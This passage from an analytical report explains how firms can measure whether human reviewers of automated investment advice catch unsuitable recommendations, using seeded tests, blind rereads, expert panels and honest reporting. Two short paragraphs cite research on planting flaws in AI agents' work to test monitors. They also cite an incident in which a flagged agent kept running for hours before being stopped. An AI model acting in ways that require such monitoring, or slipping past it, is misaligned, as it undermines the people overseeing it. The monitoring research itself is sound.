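The other 56% of alerts do not count as overrides, because the decision belonged to the client. Some clients may have read the alert and disagreed, while others may never have opened the email.

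The researchers also calculated what would have happened if the software had rebalanced every account automatically as soon as it sent an alert:

| Group | Cumulative return, September 2017 to June 2021 |
|---|---|
| Robo-adviser users, if rebalancing had been automatic | 12.85% |
| Robo-adviser users, as they actually behaved | 12.61% |
| Savers who declined the service but already held similar portfolios | 7.03% |

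On average, keeping control cost savers very little. Bianchi and Brière give the annual cost as 0.025% in their introduction and 0.054% in their detailed analysis. The cumulative returns fit the higher figure, which comes to about €19 a year on an average plan of €34,811.

The gap between the users and the savers who declined is much larger but harder to interpret, because the savers chose whether to join, and those who did may have differed in ways the researchers could not observe. Only about 2% of the employees who had access to the service by November 2018 had taken it up. The researchers got similar results with other comparison groups, which makes the finding more convincing but does not rule out such differences. Brière works for Amundi, the asset manager whose accounts supplied the data, although the authors state that they have no material interest in the results.

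The average cost is small, but it varies widely between savers. Automatic rebalancing would have earned a saver at the edge of the worst-affected 5% an extra 2.9% a year, while a saver at the edge of the best-off 5% earned 1.3% a year more by keeping control. An average near zero can therefore include many costly decisions and many lucky or sensible ones. A team of reviewers can also average near zero if its good and bad overrides cancel out.

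Returns also don't show whether ignoring an alert suited the saver. Savers who ignored a proposal to buy more shares after the fall of early 2020 missed part of the recovery. But a saver who needed the money within months, like the house buyer, would have been right to ignore it even though prices later rose. The study measures how keeping control affected returns, so it cannot show how many savers had a good reason to ignore an alert.

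### What advisers achieve without changing the portfolio

Human advisers can make a difference even when they override nothing. *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2025) studied a large US hybrid service between 2014 and 2018. An earlier version, *Algorithm Aversion* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2023), identifies the service as Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services. An algorithm chose and managed the portfolios, while human advisers explained the financial plan, answered questions and helped with matters such as tax and debt.

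Advisers played "virtually no role" in deciding how clients' money was allocated, so a count of portfolio overrides would have been close to zero for nearly all of them. They differed in the share of clients they kept, and the researchers used that share to divide them into two groups. When classifying each client's adviser, the researchers left that client out of the calculation. The service had assigned clients based on which adviser was free for a first call, which made the assignment close to random.

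After three years, 90.6% of clients with a high-retention adviser were still in the service, compared with 86.8% of those with a low-retention adviser. The difference was larger after the market fell. According to the 2023 version, clients of low-retention advisers left at a rate of 0.37% a month after the market rose and 0.51% after it fell. For clients of high-retention advisers, the rate was just under 0.3% either way.

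The timing of conversations may explain why. High-retention advisers met their clients more often in normal times. Low-retention advisers became more active only after poor returns, when it was apparently too late to reassure people. Clients who left a low-retention adviser were also more likely to say they disagreed with the service's methods or wanted to manage their own money, while those who left a high-retention adviser more often mentioned the cost.

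Greig and colleagues estimate that the better relationship was worth as much to clients as an extra return of 0.3% a year, and that the firm gained about 0.26% of the assets it managed. Both figures come from a model of how much clients valued the service, based on their decisions to stay or leave. The estimates compare one group of advisers with another, so they do not show what would happen if a firm had no human advisers.

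If the invented firm's reviewers phone 200 clients a month and approve every recommendation they discuss, the calls don't raise the intervention rate. The calls may still help clients understand their portfolios and avoid panic selling. To find out, a firm could log the calls separately and compare how many clients leave after a market fall among those who were called and those who weren't, ideally choosing at random whom to call.

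Keeping clients in the service is not always good for them, though. Greig works at Vanguard, and clients in the study held about 97% of their money in the provider's own products, so the firm had an interest in keeping them. Clients who leave may also stay invested elsewhere. If the house buyer wanted to sell the balanced portfolio after share prices fell, an adviser who talked them out of it could put the rest of the deposit at risk.

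## Testing whether reviewers catch bad advice

A firm has to produce its own evidence of whether reviewers catch bad advice, because investment advice has no equivalent of a loan default to show who was right. It can plant unsuitable recommendations among real ones, have someone reread a sample of files, ask experts to judge disputed cases and follow what happens to clients, or look at how reviewers spend their time.

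At the invented firm, the four tests might cost this much:

| Test | What it measures | Staff time a month | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded tests | How reviewers handle cases with a known answer | 35 hours | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Blind second review | Unsuitable advice that reviewers approved or never saw | 40 hours | Both readers may miss the same things |
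| Expert panel and client outcomes | Whether advice was suitable, and whether clients came to harm | 15 hours, plus data work | Experts disagree, and outcomes arrive late |
| Review time and behaviour | Whether reviewers looked at the evidence | 5 hours | Opening a document is not the same as reading it |

The total of 95 hours is most of one full-time reviewer's month, on top of the 400 hours the firm already spends on reviews.

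### Building a realistic seeded test

The easiest way to make a seeded test is to take a real file with suitable advice, remove everything that identifies the client and change one fact. For example, a saver who had 15 years to invest now needs the money in two, but the recommended portfolio stays the same. The firm's own past mistakes make better tests because they reflect how its system fails. Two experienced advisers should separately confirm that the advice is unsuitable and that the file contains enough information to show it.

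Some tests should use advice with necessary information missing. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. People may well miss omissions too, since nothing on the page looks wrong when a warning is missing. A firm could test for this with a letter that doesn't mention a fund's withdrawal restrictions.

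The tests also need to vary in difficulty. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses subtle, clear and blatant errors, and spreads them over several copies of each paper so that no copy contains too many. In the house buyer's case, a blatant test would put the purchase date on the first page, a clear one would put it in the comments box, and a subtle one would mention flat viewings in the notes of an old phone call. Advice files are short, so one error per file is enough.

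A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error, so the firm also needs control cases in which experts have confirmed that the advice is suitable. The same problem arises in airport security. In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) found that the rate at which cabin baggage screeners raised alarms when there was no planted threat ranged from 0% to 19%, depending on the screener. A few of those alarms may have been for real prohibited items, so the researchers preferred test images of bags known to be harmless.

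The invented firm could use 25 test cases with unsuitable advice and 25 controls a month. If each unsuitable case takes 45 minutes to prepare and each control takes 15, preparation takes 25 hours. Reviewing all 50 takes another 10 hours.

### Keeping tests away from clients and hidden from reviewers

Each test should belong to a made-up client with no account and no link to the firm's trading or email systems. The software should block the test from being released whatever the reviewer decides, and someone outside the review team should check every evening that no test has left the queue. Before starting, the firm should approve a few tests to check that the block works. If reviewers phone clients, the number on the file should reach a colleague who can play the client.

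A test counts as caught only if the reviewer objects to the planted problem. Rejecting the house buyer's portfolio because its charges look high, for example, wouldn't count. Reviewers may also notice a problem and approve the advice anyway, so it helps to have them rate their agreement with each recommendation from 1 to 5. When the experts in *EduPanel* gave such ratings, an output with a planted error scored lower than a correct one 77% of the time. The firm should leave all tests and controls out of its override rate.

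Reviewers should know that they will be tested, but not when. They will learn to recognise the tests if every one has a new account number or arrives on a Monday. The firm can give different reviewers different versions and stop using a case once people have discussed it. Telling reviewers what they missed helps them learn, but it also shows them what a test looks like. A weekly summary is a reasonable compromise.

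The ICO's options for auditing human review include "mystery shopping", in which the firm uses deliberately misleading information to check that the reviewer's input is meaningful. The ICO also expects a written test plan with the sample size, target accuracy and acceptable margin of error.

### What airports have learned from planted threats

Airports have run seeded tests for decades. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. Screeners press a button when they see a threat and immediately learn whether it was a test. In the UK, the Department for Transport's *Threat image projection (TIP) library software* provides an approved set of images. The European Union paper on human oversight recommends the technique for keeping people alert when they monitor automated decisions.

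The best evidence that planted images measure screeners' ability to find real prohibited items comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. They analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, and compared the results with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored well on the planted images were also more likely to find the real items.

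The airport screeners scored higher on planted images than in the covert tests, where they found 79% of the items. Buser and colleagues cite earlier research in which screeners at another airport thought about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic. An advice firm should expect the same bias, so reviewers who catch 80% of planted errors probably catch a smaller share of real ones.

Average scores at the airport also rose over the four years, until many screeners were close to the maximum and the test barely measured differences between them. They may have become more skilled or just more familiar with the images, and the researchers could not separate the two effects. They advise replacing the easiest images once the average approaches 90%. A firm whose reviewers catch nearly every test should write harder ones before concluding that they are good at spotting bad advice.

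### How many tests the firm needs

After two months, the invented firm has results from 50 tests containing unsuitable advice. If reviewers caught 40, their detection rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%. If they caught 160 out of 200 after eight months, the rate would still be 80%, but the interval would narrow to about 74% to 85%.

Judging one reviewer takes longer. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per airport screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between people and the rest from chance. That is enough to compare groups, but for decisions that affect someone's job they recommend at least 0.8, which took between 159 and 324 images. If four reviewers share 25 tests with unsuitable advice each month, each would need 16 months to reach 100. The airport figures are only a rough guide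 to investment advice, but they are a good reason not to discipline a reviewer based on a dozen tests.

Suppose reviewers also overrode 8 of 200 controls, a false-alarm rate of 4%. Together with the rate at which they caught bad advice and the firm's 7.5% override rate, this implies that about 92 of the month's 2,000 reviewed recommendations were unsuitable and that reviewers missed about 18 of them. The estimate is imprecise because the interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 2% to almost 8%, so the number of unsuitable recommendations could be anything from nearly none to about 140.

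Sending test cases straight to reviewers also leaves the triggers untested. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose planting flaws across all the work of AI agents at companies that develop AI, then counting how many get past both the automated monitors and the people behind them. They know of no published test of those human reviewers. US regulation has older precedents. Clinical laboratories, for example, must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients. Pistillo and colleagues say such tests probably overstate detection, because people behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

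The hypothetical firm could run the same test by putting some made-up clients through its whole process, including the usual questionnaire and review triggers. If 76% of the unsuitable recommendations reached a reviewer and reviewers caught 80% of those, the firm would stop only about 61% of all unsuitable recommendations.

### Rereading files without seeing the decision

Planted errors show how reviewers handle problems the firm has already thought of. To find other problems, someone has to reread real files. A second reader gets the client's record and the original recommendation, but not the first reviewer's decision or anything that happened afterwards.

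The sample has to include both advice that reviewers approved and advice that nobody reviewed, because missed errors end up in both groups. Each month, the hypothetical firm could randomly choose 125 of the 2,000 reviewed recommendations and 75 of the 8,000 others, and mix them. At 12 minutes each, checking all 200 would take 40 hours.

Over a year, the second reader covers 1,500 reviewed recommendations. Suppose the original reviewers overrode 112 of them, and a panel later confirms that 60 of those recommendations were unsuitable. The second reader finds 50 unsuitable ones, of which 40 are also among the 60. The two lists allow an estimate of the total, including the cases neither found:

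- Total ≈ 60 × 50 ÷ 40 = 75

Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Here, the second reader found 40 of the 60 cases that the original reviewers had caught, or two thirds. If the second reader also found two thirds of the other unsuitable cases, then the 50 cases on the second reader's list are two thirds of the total, which would be 75. The two lists contain 70 different cases, so both readings missed about five.

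The original reviewers therefore caught about 80% of the unsuitable recommendations (60 of 75). Their other 52 overrides were false alarms among roughly 1,425 suitable recommendations, a rate of 3.6%. This false-alarm rate is more reliable than the one from the controls because it is based on many more cases.

Suppose the second reader finds 12 unsuitable recommendations among the 900 unreviewed ones checked in a year. If the reader again catches two thirds of the unsuitable ones, the true number is about 18, or 2%. At that rate, about 160 of the 8,000 recommendations that skip review each month would be unsuitable. The second reader may catch a smaller share in these files, since most of them contain none of the warning signs that trigger a review.

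### When both readers have the same blind spot

The estimate of 75 assumes that the two readers find cases independently, meaning that a case found by one is no more likely to be found by the other. This assumption fails in practice because some errors are obvious to everyone and others to almost no one.

Suppose there were another 30 unsuitable recommendations like the house buyer's, and neither person could find any of them because the screen they both used left out the comments box. Their lists would still contain 60 and 50 cases, with 40 on both, so the estimate would still be 75 although the true total was 105. The original reviewers would have caught 57% of the unsuitable recommendations, not 80%, and no one could tell this from the figures.

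The estimate can also be too high when two readers specialise in different problems, such as pensions and debt, because they flag fewer of the same cases than they would by chance. Unconfirmed objections can also raise the estimate. If the advice in ten of the cases that only the original reviewers caught turned out to be suitable, the estimate would drop to about 63.

The bigger worry is that the second reader will miss the same errors as the reviewers. To reduce that risk, the second reader should come from another team and work from the client's original documents instead of what the reviewers see on screen. A language model could serve as an extra reader, since it may miss different errors. Litvak found that even different AI models catch only some of the same errors.

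### Deciding what was suitable

To settle whether objections were right, the firm could ask a panel of three experienced people, at least one from outside the advice team, to judge 240 cases a year. These might be the 112 overrides, 30 cases that only the second reader questioned, 30 from the unreviewed sample and 68 that nobody questioned. If each member spends 15 minutes on every case, the panel needs 180 hours a year in total.

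Members should see the file as it was on the day of the advice, without knowing who objected or what markets did next. They should vote before discussing the case. Experts will sometimes disagree, and the firm should record how often. Many split votes suggest that its definition of suitable advice is too vague to apply consistently.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) combines this kind of judgement with planted errors to test an AI tool that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. The researchers measured the tool's precision by checking by hand what it had flagged in 60 papers, and measured how well it detects mistakes by planting 90 of them in 15 papers.

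Including the 68 unquestioned cases keeps the panel from assuming that every file contains a problem, and it provides a check on the estimate from the two readers. If only about five of the 1,358 unquestioned recommendations in the year's sample were unsuitable, the panel would most likely find none in 68. Finding three would suggest a total of roughly 60. Though imprecise, that would be strong evidence of a shared blind spot.

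When a reviewer overrides the AI, the panel can judge the original and final advice, without knowing which is which, to see whether the reviewer improved it. Gaube and colleagues describe error detection as only one form of effective oversight. A more demanding form is synergy, where people intervene on bad outputs and trust good ones well enough that they and the AI together outperform either alone.

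### Why investment returns are a poor judge

The panel is still needed when investment results are available, because bad advice can make money. Suppose the house buyer's balanced portfolio has an expected return of 5% a year and a standard deviation, a measure of how much returns vary, of 10%. Under the usual assumption that returns follow a bell curve, it would make money over two years about 76% of the time, and the chance of ending up with less than the £45,000 deposit would be only about 8%. Judged by results, the reviewer who approved this portfolio would nearly always look right, even though the advice exposed the client to the risk of a loss they could not afford.

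Averaging returns over thousands of clients doesn't reliably show whether reviewers catch bad advice, because the clients all invest in the same markets at the same time. In a good year, nearly all excessively risky advice makes money, so a reviewer who moved clients into safer funds seems to have made a mistake.

Other outcomes are more closely connected to suitability:

- **Excessive risk.** The firm can count clients who need their money within two years and hold more than, say, 20% in shares. It doesn't have to wait for a crash to do this.
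- **Corrections.** Later file checks may lead the firm to change advice that a reviewer approved.
- **Early exits.** A client who planned to invest for ten years and leaves after eight months may have had the wrong portfolio, or may have lost a job.
- **Complaints.** These often point to a specific failure, but many unhappy clients never complain, and those who do may wait until prices fall.

These measures are more useful because the firm samples at random. Each month reviewers check 400 randomly chosen untriggered recommendations, while 8,000 similar ones go out unreviewed. A large difference in outcomes between the two groups of clients is therefore probably due to the review. Suppose that after a year 3% of clients with unreviewed advice have left early, compared with 2.4% of the 4,800 whose advice was reviewed. A gap that size is unlikely to be chance and would be direct evidence that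 review prevents harm. The comparison covers only untriggered cases, and a small benefit could take several years to show up.

### Review times and unopened documents

Data on reviewers' activity is available sooner. The firm's software already records how long each case takes, and it can also record which documents the reviewer opened. A 1,500-word file takes about six minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so a reviewer who approved it in 40 seconds didn't read all of it.

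An extreme case comes from American health insurance. In March 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged treatments that did not match an accepted diagnosis. Former employees said doctors then signed the rejections in batches without opening patients' files, and one of these former employees said submitting 50 took 10 seconds. Monthly scorecards showed how many cases each doctor had cleared.

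Cigna told ProPublica that its reporting was "biased and incomplete". In a July 2023 statement, Cigna (2023) described the process as a way to pay doctors faster for relatively low-cost procedures. In a longer reply, Cigna said the software uses no AI and only matches codes after treatment, for about 50 tests and procedures. It said that 94% of these claims are paid automatically, and that medical directors review claims whose codes don't match and have no incentive to deny them.

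Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that a federal judge let part of the patients' lawsuit against Cigna proceed in March 2025. The judge dismissed the claims for denied benefits but allowed the patients to amend them. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that the patients asked the court on 30 October to let the case cover 3 million people.

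If the reported times are right, the doctors could not have read the files. The rejections may still have been correct, since a mismatch between two codes can be obvious at a glance. The suitability of investment advice usually isn't, because it depends on the client's whole situation. ProPublica also found a document in which Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Similarly, a low number of complaints may not mean that an advice firm's reviews are good.

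The documents a reviewer opens may matter more than the time they spend. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on drafts with planted errors in companies' financial figures. In one experiment, the AI corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed the error. Errors got through when it did not look up such a line. According to the paper, this is not direct evidence about people, who can read a sentence and still miss its meaning.

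Reviewers can also learn to click on every document and wait, especially if the firm sets a minimum review time, so click and time records are better for finding out why a reviewer missed something than for scoring reviewers. If a reviewer misses a seeded test, the firm can check whether they opened the page with the evidence.

The firm should also measure how long it takes to act on a problem, because a faulty trading agent can keep harming the client until somebody halts it, even if a reviewer spots the fault quickly. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started looking into it three minutes later. Stopping the run took another two and a half hours.

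### What to change when the results are poor

Combining the tests helps to show what went wrong:

| Result | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers miss tests and didn't open the evidence | Too many cases, or a badly arranged screen | Cut caseloads and put the client's own words at the top |
| Reviewers open the evidence and still miss the problem | Gaps in knowledge, or unclear standards | Train them on the missed cases and define suitability more precisely |
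| Reviewers notice problems but approve anyway | Fear of blame, or refusing takes too long | Protect reviewers who object and simplify refusals |
| Reviewers override many suitable controls | Standards that are too strict or vague | Discuss the false alarms and clarify the rules |
| The second reader finds many errors in unreviewed advice | Weak triggers, or a fault in the system | Add triggers and correct the algorithm |

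If the second reader or the panel finds unsuitable advice that has already gone out, the firm should contact the clients who received it straight away, without waiting for the study to finish. If every reviewer misses the same kind of error, the firm should suspend the affected recommendations until it has fixed the cause.

Adding a second reviewer to each case may help less than expected. If one reviewer catches 80 of 100 errors and the second independently catches 80% of the rest, four get through, but more will if both tend to miss the same errors. The firm can measure the benefit by giving both reviewers the same seeded tests before it pays for a second review of every case.

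The firm should then test again with new cases. A rise in the detection rate from 80% to 90% could easily be due to chance with 50 tests before the change and 50 after, but probably not with 200 each time. At 25 tests a month, the second 200 would take eight months. The firm could temporarily run 75 a month and finish in under three.

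## Reporting intervention rates to boards, supervisors and clients

A brief web search found no robo-adviser, bank or regulator that publishes an intervention rate for investment advice. The search did not cover company filings or regulators' own sites, so a published figure may exist. A lack of published rates would not be surprising, since none of the financial regulators covered earlier requires firms to calculate one. The closest public precedent comes from California, where companies testing self-driving cars had to report how often a human driver took over.

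### What California's reports counted

Under rules dating from 2014, companies reported each year how far their test cars had driven themselves, how often they "disengaged", and why. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines a disengagement as an occasion when the technology failed or when safety required the test driver to take control immediately. At the invented firm, the nearest equivalent is an override.

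In 2019, Waymo's cars drove an average of 13,219 miles per disengagement, about 8% more than Cruise's 12,221, according to Claims Journal (2020). The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) describes the reports behind these figures as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies", so the difference does not establish that Waymo's technology was better.

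Companies did not all count the same events. Aurora's co-founder Chris Urmson complained that the numbers meant little without a clear definition (Reuters, 2020). The written definition let each company judge when safety had required a takeover, and some left out takeovers they considered unnecessary, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021). The state's own accounts of the rule also differ. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes a duty to report any switch-off, including precautionary and routine ones, which is much broader than the written definition.

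The disengagement reports were also inconsistent. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) compared those from 2015 to 2019 with crash reports. It found that companies had no uniform format before 2017 and no standard terms for causes. Some disengagements appeared in a crash report but not in the company's disengagement report, so the count could omit even takeovers that preceded a crash.

Driving conditions and drivers also varied. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* reports that companies used their testing permits for different purposes and that only Waymo and Cruise had large, general-purpose programmes. RAND's *The New AV Challenge* (2018) calls disengagements an imperfect measure because drivers accept different levels of risk and get different instructions from their employers. A nervous driver in city traffic will take over more often than a relaxed one on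 an empty road, even in the same car.

The reports also covered only testing, so a company with a permit for commercial service did not have to report disengagements on those trips. As the technology matured, the figures could leave out more of the driving that mattered to the public.

### How counting may have discouraged takeovers

Starsky Robotics, which was developing self-driving trucks, wrote on HackerNoon that it had displayed miles per disengagement on a large screen at work. Managers told staff that investors cared about the figure, and the figure improved for several weeks. Then the chief technology officer went out in the truck and found that the truck still had problems. The safety driver had stopped taking over unless the truck endangered other traffic, because he thought this helped the company.

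The measure may also have influenced where companies drove. Cruise's co-founder Kyle Vogt said companies chose demonstration routes that avoided areas with cyclists and pedestrians to keep disengagements down, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. The law firm Fenwick explains that the reports discouraged safe tests with many expected disengagements, because such tests could make a company look less ready.

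A blog post on Safe Autonomy (2020) points out that a company's takeover rate can rise for good reasons, such as when the company starts driving in rain or tells drivers to be more careful. It also describes a company that counts a takeover only if a simulation shows that the car would have hit something, so the company would leave out a takeover where the car would have missed a pedestrian by an inch.

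None of these sources measures how common such behaviour was. The blog's example is hypothetical, and Vogt ran a company that the public judged by this figure. Starsky's account is more convincing because it describes the firm's own mistake, but it concerns one company's internal screen, not the state's reports.

### What California changed

On 28 April 2026, California dropped disengagement reports. The DMV accepted companies' argument that drivers often took over for routine or discretionary reasons, and that these takeovers revealed little about safety. Under the new rules, companies report a test driver's takeover only if it was a response to a system failure. Companies also report the distance driven, hard braking during tests, and cases where a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to move it.

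Companies will use standard templates with a data dictionary, which sets the name, format and unit of each field. They no longer need to use judgement to identify some events. For example, on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or higher, a company must report any braking harder than 5 metres per second squared that lasts at least half a second and cuts the car's speed by 3 metres per second or more. Takeovers still involve some judgement, because the company has to decide whether the system had failed.

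The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* still includes disengagements, a measure some have given up on, among several tests for letting an autonomous vehicle company expand. The other tests include collisions, unplanned stops and obstruction of emergency crews.

### What carries over to investment advice

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses California's reports to argue that data collected for monitoring cannot automatically be used to rank AI systems. A fair comparison needs the same definition of an event, a similar number of chances for it to happen, similar operating conditions and similar ways of recording it.

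Override rates fail this test easily. The invented firm reports 7.5% because triggers pick most of the cases for review. A competitor with identical software, clients and reviewers would report about 3.1% if it chose all its cases at random:

- Overrides if reviewers checked all 10,000 = 142 of 1,600 triggered cases + 2% of the other 8,400 = 310
- Rate in a random sample = 310 ÷ 10,000 = 3.1%

An advice firm could have reasons to want either a low intervention rate or a high one, whereas car companies wanted few human takeovers because the press treated a low number as progress.

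Missed interventions are also harder to notice in advice than in driving. A car that needed a takeover and didn't get one may crash within seconds, while the house buyer could hold the wrong portfolio for two years without losing money. An advice firm therefore needs measures that don't depend on a reviewer's decision even more, such as its count of clients who have too much of the money they need soon invested in shares.

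### When the rate becomes a target

Suppose the invented firm's board wants reviewers to override 10% of the cases they check. Reviewers would then need 200 overrides a month instead of 150. They could easily add the other 50 by making small changes, such as cutting a £50,000 investment to £47,500, because the firm counts any change of 5% or more as material. If about 80 of the original 150 overrides involved unsuitable advice, the extra 50 would lower override precision from 53% to 40%. To detect this, the firm can look for a cluster of changes at or just above the 5% threshold. Its expert panel, which compares original and final advice blind, would also find that these changes achieved nothing.

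A target like this also gives staff a reason to leave faults unfixed, because a better questionnaire would remove the 50 overrides a month that involve house buyers and count towards the target. Managers should report the faults they have fixed next to the rate, so that a fall in the rate after a fix counts as a success.

Suppose the board wants a rate below 5%. Reviewers could quietly have 50 cases corrected and rerun, then log the new versions as approved. The clients would still get suitable advice, but the firm would lose its record of what had gone wrong. To catch this, the firm can compare the first complete recommendation in its log with what the client received, and ask for an explanation of any material difference that has no logged override.

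It would be worse if reviewers started letting doubtful advice through, as Starsky's driver did with the truck. The first and final versions of the advice would be identical, so comparing them would not reveal the problem. Seeded tests would show reviewers approving more of the planted errors.

The firm could lower its rate without changing how reviewers work. If it replaced 800 of the 1,600 triggered cases with ordinary ones, reviewers would make about 71 overrides in the remaining triggered cases and 24 in the 1,200 ordinary ones. The rate would fall to 4.75%, but 800 risky recommendations would go out unreviewed. Reporting triggered and random cases separately would expose the change, because neither rate would move much. The firm should also report how many triggered cases nobody reviewed, and have someone outside the review team approve any change to the triggers.

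The simplest precaution is to set no target for the override rate and not to base bonuses on it. The firm can instead set deadlines for fixing the causes of overrides, although someone then has to check that the fixes work.

### What each audience needs

A director can do very little with an intervention rate of 7.5% alone. The board needs to see whether the rate is changing by more than chance would explain, what caused the overrides, and who is fixing those causes and by when. It also needs an estimate of how much unsuitable advice still reaches clients.

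To check a firm's reported intervention rates, a supervisor needs more than the records the law already requires. It also needs the firm's written definitions, the full log including approvals, the history of changes to the triggers, and the results of seeded tests and second reviews. It could pick 50 cases and check whether the original recommendation, the logged decision and the client's letter agree. Test results should include the test cases, because catching 95% of blatant errors may be less impressive than catching 70% of subtle ones.

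Lin and colleagues note that the company running a system usually has the fullest data about it and an interest in the result. Raw records reduce this problem but don't remove it, since a supervisor can't recalculate rates from data the firm never logged. With a data dictionary like California's, every firm would at least have to fill in the same fields.

Clients don't need the intervention rate. The house buyer could misread 7.5% as the chance that the advice is wrong, or as evidence that reviewers are strict. Clients would find it more useful to know what a person checked in their case. For one of the 2,000 reviewed recommendations, the firm could write, "An adviser read your answers, your comments and this recommendation before we sent it." For the other 8,000, it could write, "Software produced and checked this recommendation. If you would like an adviser to read it before you invest,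 call this number."

The firm has to be able to keep that promise. If 5% of the 8,000 clients called each month, reviewers would have 400 more cases. At 12 minutes each, they would take 80 hours, or about two thirds of one reviewer's time.

### A one-page report for the invented firm

The board's report for October might look like this:

| Item | October result | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 10,000 recommendations, of which reviewers checked 2,000 before delivery | The other 8,000 had automated checks only |
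| Override rate | 150 of 2,000, or 7.5% (95% interval 6.4% to 8.7%) | September 7.1%, 12-month average 7.4%, no clear trend |
| Rate by type of case | Triggered 8.9% (142 of 1,600), random 2% (8 of 400) | No change to the triggers this month |
| Effect on clients' risk | 55 lowered, 15 raised, 20 unchanged, 60 rejected outright | Similar to September |
| Other interventions | 50 wording edits, 25 escalations that ended in approval | Six edits removed false statements |
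| Suspensions | One, lasting three working days and delaying advice to 1,500 clients | A supplier sent wrong data, which the firm now checks on arrival |
| Main causes of overrides | Money needed soon 50, contradictory answers 40, product too complex 35, other 25 | The first cause has led the list for three months |
| Planted errors caught | 160 of 200 over eight months, or 80% (95% interval 74% to 85%) | Real errors may be harder to spot |
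| Suitable advice overridden | About 3.6%, from a year of blind second reviews | Most clients had only a short delay |
| Unsuitable advice that probably reached clients | About 20 recommendations after review and 160 without review | The second figure could be anywhere from about 90 to 280 |
| Actions | Add a question about planned purchases (head of product, 30 November). Simplify the form for refusing advice (head of compliance, 15 November) | The question is a month late |
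| Decision for the board | Whether to hire a fifth reviewer | Could check 600 more cases a month and stop about 10 more unsuitable recommendations |

The estimate of unsuitable advice that reached clients is the most important line in the report. Reviewers stop about 80 unsuitable recommendations a month, but about 180 more get through, mostly in cases that nobody reviewed. A board that saw only the override rate would not know this. The report also shows that hiring another reviewer would help only a little, so directors might prefer to spend the money on better triggers or on fixing the system.

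The firm would give a supervisor the same page, with its definitions, the log and the test cases attached. A separate, more flattering version would be hard to justify later.

### When "human-reviewed" misleads

In March 2024, the US SEC (2024) announced settled charges against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for false and misleading statements about their use of AI. According to Davis Polk (2024), each had promised AI-based recommendations but had allegedly neither developed the promised algorithm nor used one to give advice. Kramer Levin reports that Delphia paid a $225,000 penalty and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the allegations.

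These cases concerned claims about software, so they are only an analogy. But a firm that exaggerates its human review would also be misdescribing how it produces advice. Wealthfront's false claim that it monitored all accounts for wash sales is closer in one respect, because it concerned oversight.

The closest example of a misleading intervention rate comes from Presto, which sold restaurants a voice system that took drive-through orders. According to Cooley PubCo (2025), Presto reported that 95% of orders were completed without human intervention. The SEC found in January 2025 that this rate counted only intervention by restaurant staff and left out workers abroad, mainly in the Philippines and India, who processed the vast majority of orders. Later, between June and December 2023, human agents still had to enter about 70% of orders in the more advanced version of the system.

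An advice firm could make the same mistake by counting only its own reviewers' interventions. If an outside contractor corrected 300 of the 2,000 recommendations before they reached the review team, and reviewers then overrode 150 others, people would have intervened in 22.5% of cases. Reporting only the reviewers' 7.5% would leave out two-thirds of the interventions and make the software look more reliable than it was.

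"Human-reviewed" can also mislead when it is partly true. If the invented firm used the phrase for all its advice, it would be wrong for four clients in five. It would also be misleading if staff had reviewed the algorithm but not the client's recommendation, or if they read the file only after the client had invested. If a reviewer checked the charges but never saw the comments box, the house buyer would reasonably assume that the check covered whether the portfolio was suitable. The firm should use the phrase only if a named person saw the relevant information before the advice was delivered and had the power to change it.

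Claims about human oversight need to be accurate because clients respond to them. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, bank customers followed advice more closely when they knew that a banker had been involved. *Transparency Features in Robo-Advice* (Jonaityte, 2026) reviews seven papers on how people respond to this kind of information. In one of them, by Sele and Chugunova, adding a human to an automated decision made people more willing to use its recommendations but made the decisions less accurate. A notice about human review can therefore raise clients' confidence even when the review makes the advice worse.

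More detail isn't always better either. In another paper in the review, a simple summary of an algorithm's past performance increased trust without making people less likely to follow its advice. A more elaborate presentation was harder to process, and people followed the advice less. The review is a working draft with a small evidence base, so a firm should test its own wording. It could show volunteers a made-up, unsuitable recommendation with and without the notice, and check whether the notice makes them more likely to accept the recommendation.

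### Whether firms should publish the rate

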